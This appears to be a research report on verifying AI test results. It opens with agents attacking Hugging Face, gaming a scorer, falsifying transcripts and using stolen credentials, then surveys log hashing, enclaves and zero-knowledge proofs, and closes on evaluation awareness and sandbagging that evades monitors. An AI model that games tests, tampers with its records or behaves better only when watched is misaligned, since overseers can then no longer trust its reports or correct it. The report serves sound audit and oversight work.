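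The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked and hoped to find clues in records of other ExploitGym runs. Stealing answers seems to have been a secondary aim. The investigators had an AI agent examine 100 of the agents that joined at the busiest time. It classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully and think the two motives often overlapped, so this ranking is plausible but uncertain.

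The agents feared a reviewer that did not exist. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had worked out. The agents' mistake was understandable because the benchmark's published code does penalise answers found by an unintended route, according to a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. If that is right, OpenAI ran the test without a protection against gaming that the benchmark's designers had provided.

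Agents imagined that someone would review their transcripts, which seems to have discouraged the simplest way of cheating, since they held back a flag that would have passed. But it also gave them a reason to falsify their records. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in doing so, and at least 96 (about 7%) made their transcript show something other than what had happened. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. In the reasoning they examined, the agents tampered to deceive the automated scorer, not people. There was no comparison group of agents who believed their transcripts would go unread, so the incident can't show how much expecting a reviewer changed the agents' behaviour overall.

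The agents also gamed the test as a group. Some with little of their budget left accepted a high risk of failing their own task to gather information about the scorer for the others. An auditor who read only one of these runs might see just an agent that failed. The evidence of gaming would be in the messages that recruited that agent and in the runs where other agents used what it found.

Much of the motive came from broken tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An auditor could have flagged them by checking the benchmark beforehand, without any access to the models.

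Most agents understood that the attack was out of bounds. One refused to join, and a few limited what they did, but such concerns rarely made a difference. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

For anyone interested in test scores, the largest gap in the findings concerns the agents' final submissions. The investigators did not study these carefully, partly because many of the agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. They therefore cannot say how many ExploitGym passes were false, or whether the cheating distorted any score that OpenAI used.

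### Using AI to investigate AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average were 2 million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote summaries. People chose the questions, read selected passages and messages, and checked as much of the AI's work as they could. They had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches.

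Wijk and colleagues doubt this analysis for three reasons. The first is that it contains errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice the missing data, and they expect that other errors remain. The search for falsified transcripts also missed cases they knew about, so they treat the count of 96 as a minimum.

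They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have made it sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

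Their last concern is that the analysis agents might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were asking a model to report on misconduct by copies of itself. They noticed no lies but are not confident they would have. A LessWrong commenter argues that the method would fail completely if models were scheming together, which seems right. Using another company's model for some of the searches would have been a useful check, but the report doesn't explain whether OpenAI would have allowed it.

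These doubts apply most to claims about motives and deception, which depend heavily on an AI's judgment. An AI sympathetic to the agents would make them look better than they were. The doubts apply less to the count of messages on the board, which requires little judgment.

### How OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, but their work informed it, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

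OpenAI's report covers much that the outsiders could not examine. According to the report, agents were already leaving each other messages in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. OpenAI disclosed them voluntarily and alone decided which ones to include.

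The company also offers an explanation for the behaviour, based on its review of past training. The review found that models had earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to use, and that such behaviour increased during training runs that contributed to the main model. The explanation fits what the investigators saw, but they could not test it because they had no access to the training records.

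The two reports emphasize different motives. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, which matches what Fortune (2026) had reported in July. The investigators emphasize agents that already had the flag and wanted to know how the grader would judge it. Hiding the answers would do little to stop such agents.

The reports are harder to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, but the investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have been describing different runs, or its monitors may use a separate log, but neither report settles which explanation, if either, is correct. This matters because a monitor that reads falsified records could miss the next attack.

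The table sorts some of the main claims by what supports them.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Investigators' analysis of the transcripts, using AI |
| The transcripts cover nearly all agents on the board | Investigators' random sample of messages |
| OpenAI did not redact the transcripts it supplied | OpenAI's attestation; investigators noticed no redactions |
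| The investigators missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's attestation; investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July |
| The main model was never intended for release | OpenAI's statement |
| Agents did not alter the board before OpenAI copied it | Investigators think alteration unlikely but could not rule it out |
| Training rewarded similar cheating | OpenAI's report only |
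| OpenAI's current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach | OpenAI's report only |

### The limits of a short investigation

The investigators reconstructed what happened in considerable detail and gave the public a better explanation of why. Unlike ordinary auditors, they knew that something had gone wrong and roughly where to look. The message board also let them follow a plan from one agent to another.

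It is hard to estimate how common the behaviour is from these transcripts, because OpenAI selected them from agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion. Falsified entries appeared in 7% of the selected transcripts, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The rate among the others could be close to zero, or they could have cheated in ways that left no trace on the board.

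Finding the cause would have required experiments. The investigators could have given the same model only solvable tasks, or told it that nobody would read its transcripts, to see whether it still tried to fool the scorer. But OpenAI had shut down the main model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it meant outsiders could only study records of one event.

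An investigation like this also depends on somebody noticing an incident. OpenAI's staff had seen agents using a message board in June, but outsiders came in only after another company had been attacked. One LessWrong commenter wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently severe incidents, with access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Under such a law, investigators would not need an invitation after a serious breach. The law would not help with Larch's coding score, because dropping six crashed tasks harms nobody outside the company and does not alert anyone.

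## How can an auditor know that the runs shown are genuine and complete?

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could tell that transcripts were missing because they also had a copy of the agents' message board. An auditor of ordinary test scores rarely has a second record like that.

Larch could hand over 100 transcripts that look genuine and still mislead the auditor. It may have run the test several times and withheld the other runs, tested a different model from the one it sells, or edited the records afterwards.

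### The best of many runs

The best evidence on omitted runs comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many private variants and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none.

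Every vote for those variants may have been sincere. The bias comes from choosing among them afterwards, because a measured score is partly luck. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and the errors in their scores are independent and follow the normal bell curve. The highest of n such scores exceeds the true value, on average, by

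n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

standard errors, where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. For ten variants this comes to about 1.54. If the standard error is 2 points, the best of the ten will score about 3.1 points too high on average, even though it is no better than the other nine. The figure is 1.16 standard errors for five variants and about 2.0 for 27, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

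Larch's five runs fixed between 66 and 71 bugs, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The formula predicts that the best of five runs will beat the true value by about 2.4 points, and Larch's best run beat the mean of its five runs by 2.6.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so the gap was ordinary noise, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

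The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues also simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They accept that developers have good reasons to test variants privately, since a project often ends with several candidates that are good at different things. They therefore recommend limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time, and publishing every score.

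### Reruns and secret questions

An auditor can deal with a lucky score by running the test again. If the auditor runs Larch's benchmark four more times and averages the results, the standard error falls from 2 points to 1. If that average were 68.4, the auditor couldn't prove that Larch had picked its best run, because a gap of 2.6 points between one run and the average of four others is quite likely to occur by chance. But the auditor could publish the 68.4, which is a better estimate whatever Larch did. A rerun would also expose a score that Larch had made up, unless it was close to the true one.

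Rerunning the test doesn't reveal how many runs Larch made, and it works only if Larch supplies the right model. It also reproduces any advantage the model gained from training on the test.

Secret test items address the training problem. If the auditor writes 100 new bugs that Larch has never seen, the model can't have memorised the fixes, and Larch can't have picked the variant that does best on them. But an auditor who sends the bugs through Larch's own interface gives Larch a copy, so they are hard to keep secret for long. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' questions without consent. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive material that would later show whether a model had trained on the test. The auditor could use it to detect a breach only after it had happened, and would still need new questions for the next audit.

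### Registering the plan

Larch can legitimately handle crashes, time limits and the number of attempts in many ways, but it can abuse this freedom by waiting to see which choices give the best score. Registering a plan with the auditor before the runs prevents this. For example, Larch could commit to running one named checkpoint five times, reporting the mean and repeating any task that crashes. Dropping the six crashed tasks would then visibly breach the plan.

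For tests of dangerous abilities, the plan also needs to define what counts as a bad result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered these criteria beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Otherwise, a company could see a worrying score and then decide that it is acceptable.

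A registered plan is most convincing when nobody could have tried the test first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) ensured this by registering a plan to test models that didn't exist yet. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered their protocol on 25 March 2026, along with a rule for which future models would qualify. They applied the protocol to six models released later and treated only the first as the confirmatory test.

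Larch has its model before anyone else does, so it could run the benchmark privately, find the plan that gives the most flattering results and then register it. Registration is much stronger if Larch commits to the plan before training ends, or if the auditor supplies new bugs after Larch has registered.

Readers also need to know whether a plan existed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting test results, shows which details a developer has left out. It sets no pass mark, so readers have to decide how much an omission matters.

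### Fingerprints for models and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Larch can publish the hash of its model's weights before a test without revealing the weights. If an auditor later hashes the weights used to serve customers and gets the same result, Larch tested the model it sells.

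Logs can be protected in a similar way. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing or deleting one breaks the chain from that point on. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that does this for AI-assisted work. The library adds tens of microseconds per entry, which is negligible for an agent that works for minutes or hours. It detected every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials, but the mathematics more or less guarantees that result, so the trials mainly show that the code works.

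Larch could still rewrite the whole chain from the beginning if nobody outside the company had a copy of the latest hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) suggests storing hashes on a blockchain or with an alternative like a trusted timestamping service. It calls the resulting claim "intentionally limited". The hash proves that a record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since, but the record may have been false from the start. If OpenAI had hashed its transcripts in July, the entries that its agents had falsified would still have matched their hashes.

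Commitments also make it harder to prepare for a spot check. *SciCheck* (2026) applies the idea to training. A developer divides a training run into segments, saves the model at the start and end of each, and publishes a hash that covers all these records. After that, a random draw selects the segments to check, using a source of randomness that didn't exist when the developer committed. The verifier reruns those segments and measures how close the results are to the recorded ones.

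An auditor of tests could use the same order of events, with the developer committing to its transcripts before the auditor chooses which to check. Suppose that Larch had forged 11 of its 100 transcripts and committed to all 100. If the auditor then drew 20 at random, there would be about a 93% chance of drawing at least one forgery. Recognising a forgery would be harder than in training, because an agent can fix a bug in one honest run and fail in the next, so a rerun with a different result wouldn't prove that the transcript was forged. The auditor could instead feed the transcript back through the model and check how likely the model was to write each passage. A passage that came from a different model, or that somebody at Larch had edited, might be suspiciously improbable.

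### Is the tested model the one on sale?

Customers reach most commercial models through an interface, so they can't hash the weights to check which model is answering. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that a model on Chatbot Arena was the same as the one on the developer's public interface. An outsider can only look for statistical differences in the answers.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider is secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model, by measuring how surprising the responses would be if they came from the advertised one. With 10% of the responses swapped, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 services that had not swapped models. Those services ran two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Ordinary differences in settings make substitution harder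 to detect because they also change how surprising the responses are.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another statistical check and tests it on compressed models, models with extra training and complete replacements. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider could evade such checks by randomly mixing answers from two models, or by detecting benchmark questions and sending them to the advertised model, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests.

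These methods are well suited to catching a provider that swaps models on a large scale to save money, but less suited to settling a dispute about two similar checkpoints from the same developer, which may differ on hacking tasks and hardly at all elsewhere. To tell such checkpoints apart, an auditor would probably need to see the weights or the systems that serve them.

### Looking for missing runs

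Hashes can't reveal a run that Larch never logged. To find one, an auditor needs a second record that would contain some trace of it, as the message board did for the Hugging Face agents.

An auditor could use records of computing power to check that the runs shown are genuine and complete. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue a receipt for each job. If the receipts add up to a data centre's full capacity, none is left for an undeclared job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a slightly weaker argument, in which the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain to carry out a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines this accounting with rerunning random samples of declared jobs, since a company with little spare computing power has less available to fake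 them.

This works much better for large training runs than for tests. Suppose one run of Larch's benchmark uses 200 chip-hours and Larch owns 10,000 chips. In a month, those chips provide about 7.2 million chip-hours, so four hidden runs would account for roughly 0.01% of the total. Ordinary inefficiency would easily hide them. For example, chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so they do more work than the job needs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also points out that a power meter alone can't confirm that the declared computation ran.

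An auditor would have a better chance with more detailed records. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI models in use, the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count the tokens in every request. If Larch's testing team used a similar service, the auditor could compare the tokens charged to the team with the tokens in the transcripts. If the team was charged for five runs' worth of tokens but the transcripts covered only one run, the auditor could ask for an explanation. But Larch keeps the token records too, and it could run the extra tests from another account.

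Some of the most useful checks need no special technology. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and comparisons between public and private documents. They also think auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. An engineer who remembers runs the company left out could, if free to talk, give an auditor more information than measurements of power use would.

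### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer where a program can run without interference from the machine's owner. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use enclaves to handle fingerprints and protect cryptographic keys. Through a process called remote attestation, the hardware can also sign a statement of which program it loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check it.

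*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The enclave starts a published program and signs a statement identifying it, and both parties check the signature. The auditor then sends in the test and the developer sends in the weights, both encrypted so that only the program in the enclave can read them. The program runs the test, and the hardware signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the result. That statement goes into a public log. Later, customers can ask for proof that the model answering them has the same hash.

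Larch couldn't swap the model or change the score without breaking the link between the hashes. Larch wouldn't see the secret bugs, and the auditor wouldn't see the weights.

The prototype was slow. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost about 48 times as much in the enclave ($5.80) as on the graphics chip ($0.12). (They give a ratio of 21.7, which matches the price on ordinary processors without an enclave.) Compression also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 58.9% to 51.4%.

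Newer chips have removed most of this overhead. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran attested tests on three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, using an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. Measuring and signing everything added 0.9% to 2.5% to the time for MMLU when the questions fitted in protected memory, and 7.7% to 11.2% when the program had to read them from outside. Those figures exclude the overhead of the enclave itself, because the comparison runs also used one.

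Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that remaining slowdown on newer B200 chips. Running models in protected mode reduced speed by about 1% to 3% with the right configuration, including for a model with 229 billion parameters, and by 30% to 40% with some standard software. Training slowed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and may have an interest in reporting low figures, although they say that Nvidia independently reports similar ones. They measured only speed and assumed that the protection was secure.

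The case is weaker on security. An auditor has to trust the chip's maker. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connections to memory, and Larch would have plenty of opportunity for those if the machine were in its own building. A machine in a neutral data centre would be safer.

Deployment has also lagged behind the research. *Beyond Training* rates attested use of models as "near-term", and found that none of the four companies' model interfaces offered it as of May 2026. It attributes this more to product decisions than to missing technology. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried a system for mutually private tests in H100 enclaves, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

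### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets Larch convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers that went into it. Larch could prove that the model with a particular commitment produced a particular output while keeping the weights secret. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so the auditor doesn't need to trust a chip maker.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) design a version for audits in *zkLLMPoT*. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then reveals the test texts, and the developer runs the committed model on them and proves the score. Larch couldn't switch to another model or train on the texts, because it would have committed to the weights before seeing the texts.

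The difficulty is how long a proof takes to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *DiFR* (2025) give proof times for earlier systems, including zkLLM.

| System | Size of model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI* | 7 billion parameters | One use of the model | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM, in *DiFR* | 13 billion | One pass through the model | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment |
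| A general-purpose system, in *DiFR* | 7 billion | One token | About 2,646 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | The main operations for a 512-token text | 131 seconds |

A model normally needs one pass for each token it writes. At 803 seconds per pass, proving a 2,000-token answer would take over 18 days. zkLLMPoT is much faster partly because it scores an existing text, so one pass covers all 512 tokens. But the 131 seconds come from timing the main operations separately, not from a complete proof of a test.

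Agent tests would be far more demanding. If the time required grew in proportion to length, a transcript of a million tokens would take about three days at zkLLMPoT's rate, and 100 of them would take about ten months on the same equipment. These estimates are for a model with 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are probably much larger.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its method supports the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 and keeps proof size and checking time constant. That would help the auditor check the proof, but it doesn't make the proof quick for the developer to produce. *Beyond Training* says the technique still needs research and found no vendor that offered it.

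Methods that need less computation provide weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes one that commits to a model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens randomly chosen parts for inspection. It relies on weaker assumptions than cryptography normally does and reveals some of the weights to the person checking. An auditor working on Larch's premises might accept these weaknesses, but the method would be a poor basis for a public proof.

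### A valid proof of a misleading score

Suppose Larch runs its benchmark in an enclave, with a harness that hints at the fix for each bug. The hardware signs a true statement that this model, in this harness, scored 71% on these bugs. Neither that statement nor a zero-knowledge proof of the same calculation would show that the harness gave hints, or that the invoice grader checks only twelve totals. The USACO harness that inserted solutions into 107 problems would have passed both kinds of check, so someone still has to read the code that the hash identifies.

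Somebody also has to read the transcripts. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave releases only a single combined result. That keeps secret questions protected, but it would also hide the fact that a model had downloaded eleven fixes. To look for task-level cheating, an auditor would have to write the test program to release the transcripts too, at least to the auditor.

Valid proofs don't establish completeness either. Larch could make ten attested runs and publish only the best, and the signature would still be valid. Requiring every result to go into a public log would help, but Larch might be able to stop the machine when a run was going badly, before it produced a result. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that only interrupt the service. The log would therefore need an entry at the start of each run, so that an auditor could see which runs were abandoned.

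Keeping the questions secret is a neater solution. If only the auditor can load the bugs into the enclave, Larch can't run the test without the auditor's help, so the auditor knows how many runs took place. This doesn't work for a public benchmark, because Larch can practise on it elsewhere as often as it likes before making one attested run.

These studies also don't show that attestation works for a long agent test. The two attested prototypes used tasks such as multiple-choice questions, translation and summaries. An agent that repairs software also needs tools and perhaps internet access, and the auditor has to trust every part of that environment outside the enclave.

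### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues place many of these methods on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describes how much confidence an audit of a company deserves. The AL1 to AL3 scale for Europe instead describes what access an evaluator gets. The readiness estimates date from January 2026, and the cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors receive | What they do | What can escape them |
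|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Interface access to several versions of a model; some private information about it | Run private tests; review documents; interview key staff | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing power; interviews across the company | Rerun a sample of the company's tests; check that the audited model is the deployed one | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
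| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; detailed logs backed by cryptography; relevant internal messages | Monitor models and computing power continuously; review major decisions as they happen | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring systems or the supply of chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems; full access for several independent teams | Verify hardware, and destroy samples to look for tampering; make unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

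In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that current practice reached AAL-1 at best, and only in some very recent assessments. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be ready by early to mid-2026, and possibly AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

OpenAI's November agreements contain parts of AAL-2, since METR and Transluce can read records of the company's own tests. But each agreement covers a narrow subject, and Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks. The agreements don't appear to include records of computing power, which would help an auditor look for runs that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

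The scale is designed to judge whole companies, so it can make protecting a single score seem further off than it is. Tamper-evident logs across a company's systems belong to AAL-4, but Larch could start hashing its test logs almost immediately, and an auditor could write secret bugs for an audit at AAL-1.

According to Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-2 audit can detect cherry-picked test results. It would probably catch Larch if the other four runs were still in the test database and the auditors happened to sample that benchmark. At that level, though, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. If Larch had moved the four runs to a system it never mentioned, the auditors would probably need the wider access of AAL-3 to find them.

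## What if the model behaves differently when it is tested?

A test result could still mislead even if the auditor had all of Larch's transcripts, a harness free of hints and proof that the tested model is the one on sale. Every test assumes that the model would act in much the same way in ordinary use. That assumption is fairly safe when the test asks for a bug fix, because a model that can repair the invoicing library in a test can presumably repair it for a customer. It is much less safe when the test is meant to show whether the model lies to users or sabotages its work, because a model that recognises such a test may behave better until the test ends.

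At least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites the case from Anthropic's documentation.

### How researchers measure awareness

Developers mostly measure evaluation awareness by having a second AI model read the tested model's chain of thought and flag statements such as "this looks like a test". This takes little effort and gives a figure for every run, but it misses cases where the tested model recognizes a test without writing that down.

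An evaluator can also ask the model afterwards whether the interaction was a test. But the question itself may make the model suspect one, so the evaluator can't tell from the answer what the model had recognised while it was working. The evaluator also has to ask about real conversations, because a model that calls everything a test would identify every test correctly without being able to distinguish tests from real use.

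The third method is to alter the cues and see whether behaviour changes. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is better evidence than a count of statements because it shows that the reasoning affected what the model did. However, it gives only an average effect, and the model may still recognise the test after the researchers delete the sentence that says so.

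The effect also varies between models. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* and find it mixed. In one study of open models, adding or removing statements of awareness had at most a small effect on the answers.

### What a falling rate can mean

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised just as many but mentioned it less often. OpenAI repeats Apollo's warning that the figures can't show which explanation is correct. The length of the model's reasoning could also affect the count, since a shorter chain of thought has less room for such remarks.

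Two measures of test awareness moved in opposite directions between two Claude models that AISI tested. Donnelly and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time when AISI asked it afterwards, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of being tested in the chain of thought fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the chains of thought would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, even though the ability to recognise a test had more than tripled.

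For OpenAI's next flagship, the rate rose with the reasoning setting instead. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that Apollo found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported and 50.6% at the highest.

| Tester and setting | Model | Stated awareness | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, alignment tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | 43% (GPT-5.5 checkpoint) |
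| AISI, unprompted sabotage test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.2% | – |
| AISI, test that continues earlier sabotage | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% | – |
| Apollo, "xhigh" reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Apollo, "max" reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% | – |
| OpenAI, simulated internal coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

These rates don't form a single trend, because they come from different tests and settings. GPT-5.5, for example, has rates of both 43% and 27.7%. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it didn't have access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. That is hard to reconcile with the 16% figure from July, unless Apollo had access then and had lost it by September.

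A model can also recognise that it is being tested but misjudge what the test is for. In one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Such a mistake could skew the result in either direction, for instance if the model focuses on being scrupulously honest in a test of coding skill.

### How much awareness can distort a result

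Suppose that Larch's model deceives its users in 2% of test runs. In the worst case, it never does so in a run that it recognises as a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the runs, and those runs are otherwise like the rest, then its rate of deception in the remaining runs is

2% / (1 − *a*)

If *a* is 16%, the rate is about 2.4%, so the test result was nearly right. The rate rises to about 4% if *a* is 50.6%, and to 20% if *a* is 90%. Stated awareness at the level Apollo found in GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore distort the result only slightly if the model recognised no other runs as tests. The distortion would be much larger if it also recognised most of the other runs without mentioning it.

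A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. About 60 clean random runs would normally rule out a problem rate above 5%. But if the model recognised half of them as tests, only the other 30 are evidence about ordinary use, and they rule out only rates above about 10%.

Apollo similarly believes that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour do not provide substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them.

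A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges that seemed to have accidental internet access. In 60 of 499 samples, Astra attacked open-source software outside the challenge. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on the real internet. AISI is still studying this. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted out of bounds, so a model's mistaken belief that it is being tested can cause harm.

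### When the reasoning reveals less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over how its reasoning looks. Much of the decline in monitorability comes from shorter reasoning, and on several tests the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length. On other tests, Astra's reasoning remains less informative even at the same length.

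The most worrying result for auditors is that when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, known as sandbagging, the model could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is weak evidence that it sandbags unprompted.

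If a model behaves differently when it is tested, that changes what an auditor can infer from a low score. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, OpenAI conceded in Astra's system card that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already underperforming on safety tasks. He is well placed to suspect this, but it is only one researcher's suspicion.

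GPT-5.6 Sol had done better on this point. Its accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly. But that test covers only one kind of incentive, and the model might have ignored the incentive because it recognised that it was being tested.

### What deeper access adds

Apollo argues that evaluators who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers may soon find it hard to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. It wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, the model's activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. It also wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that something else works as well.

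Access to raw reasoning has the clearest value. Without it, Apollo couldn't compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody could repeat the o3 experiment, which required editing the model's reasoning as well as reading it.

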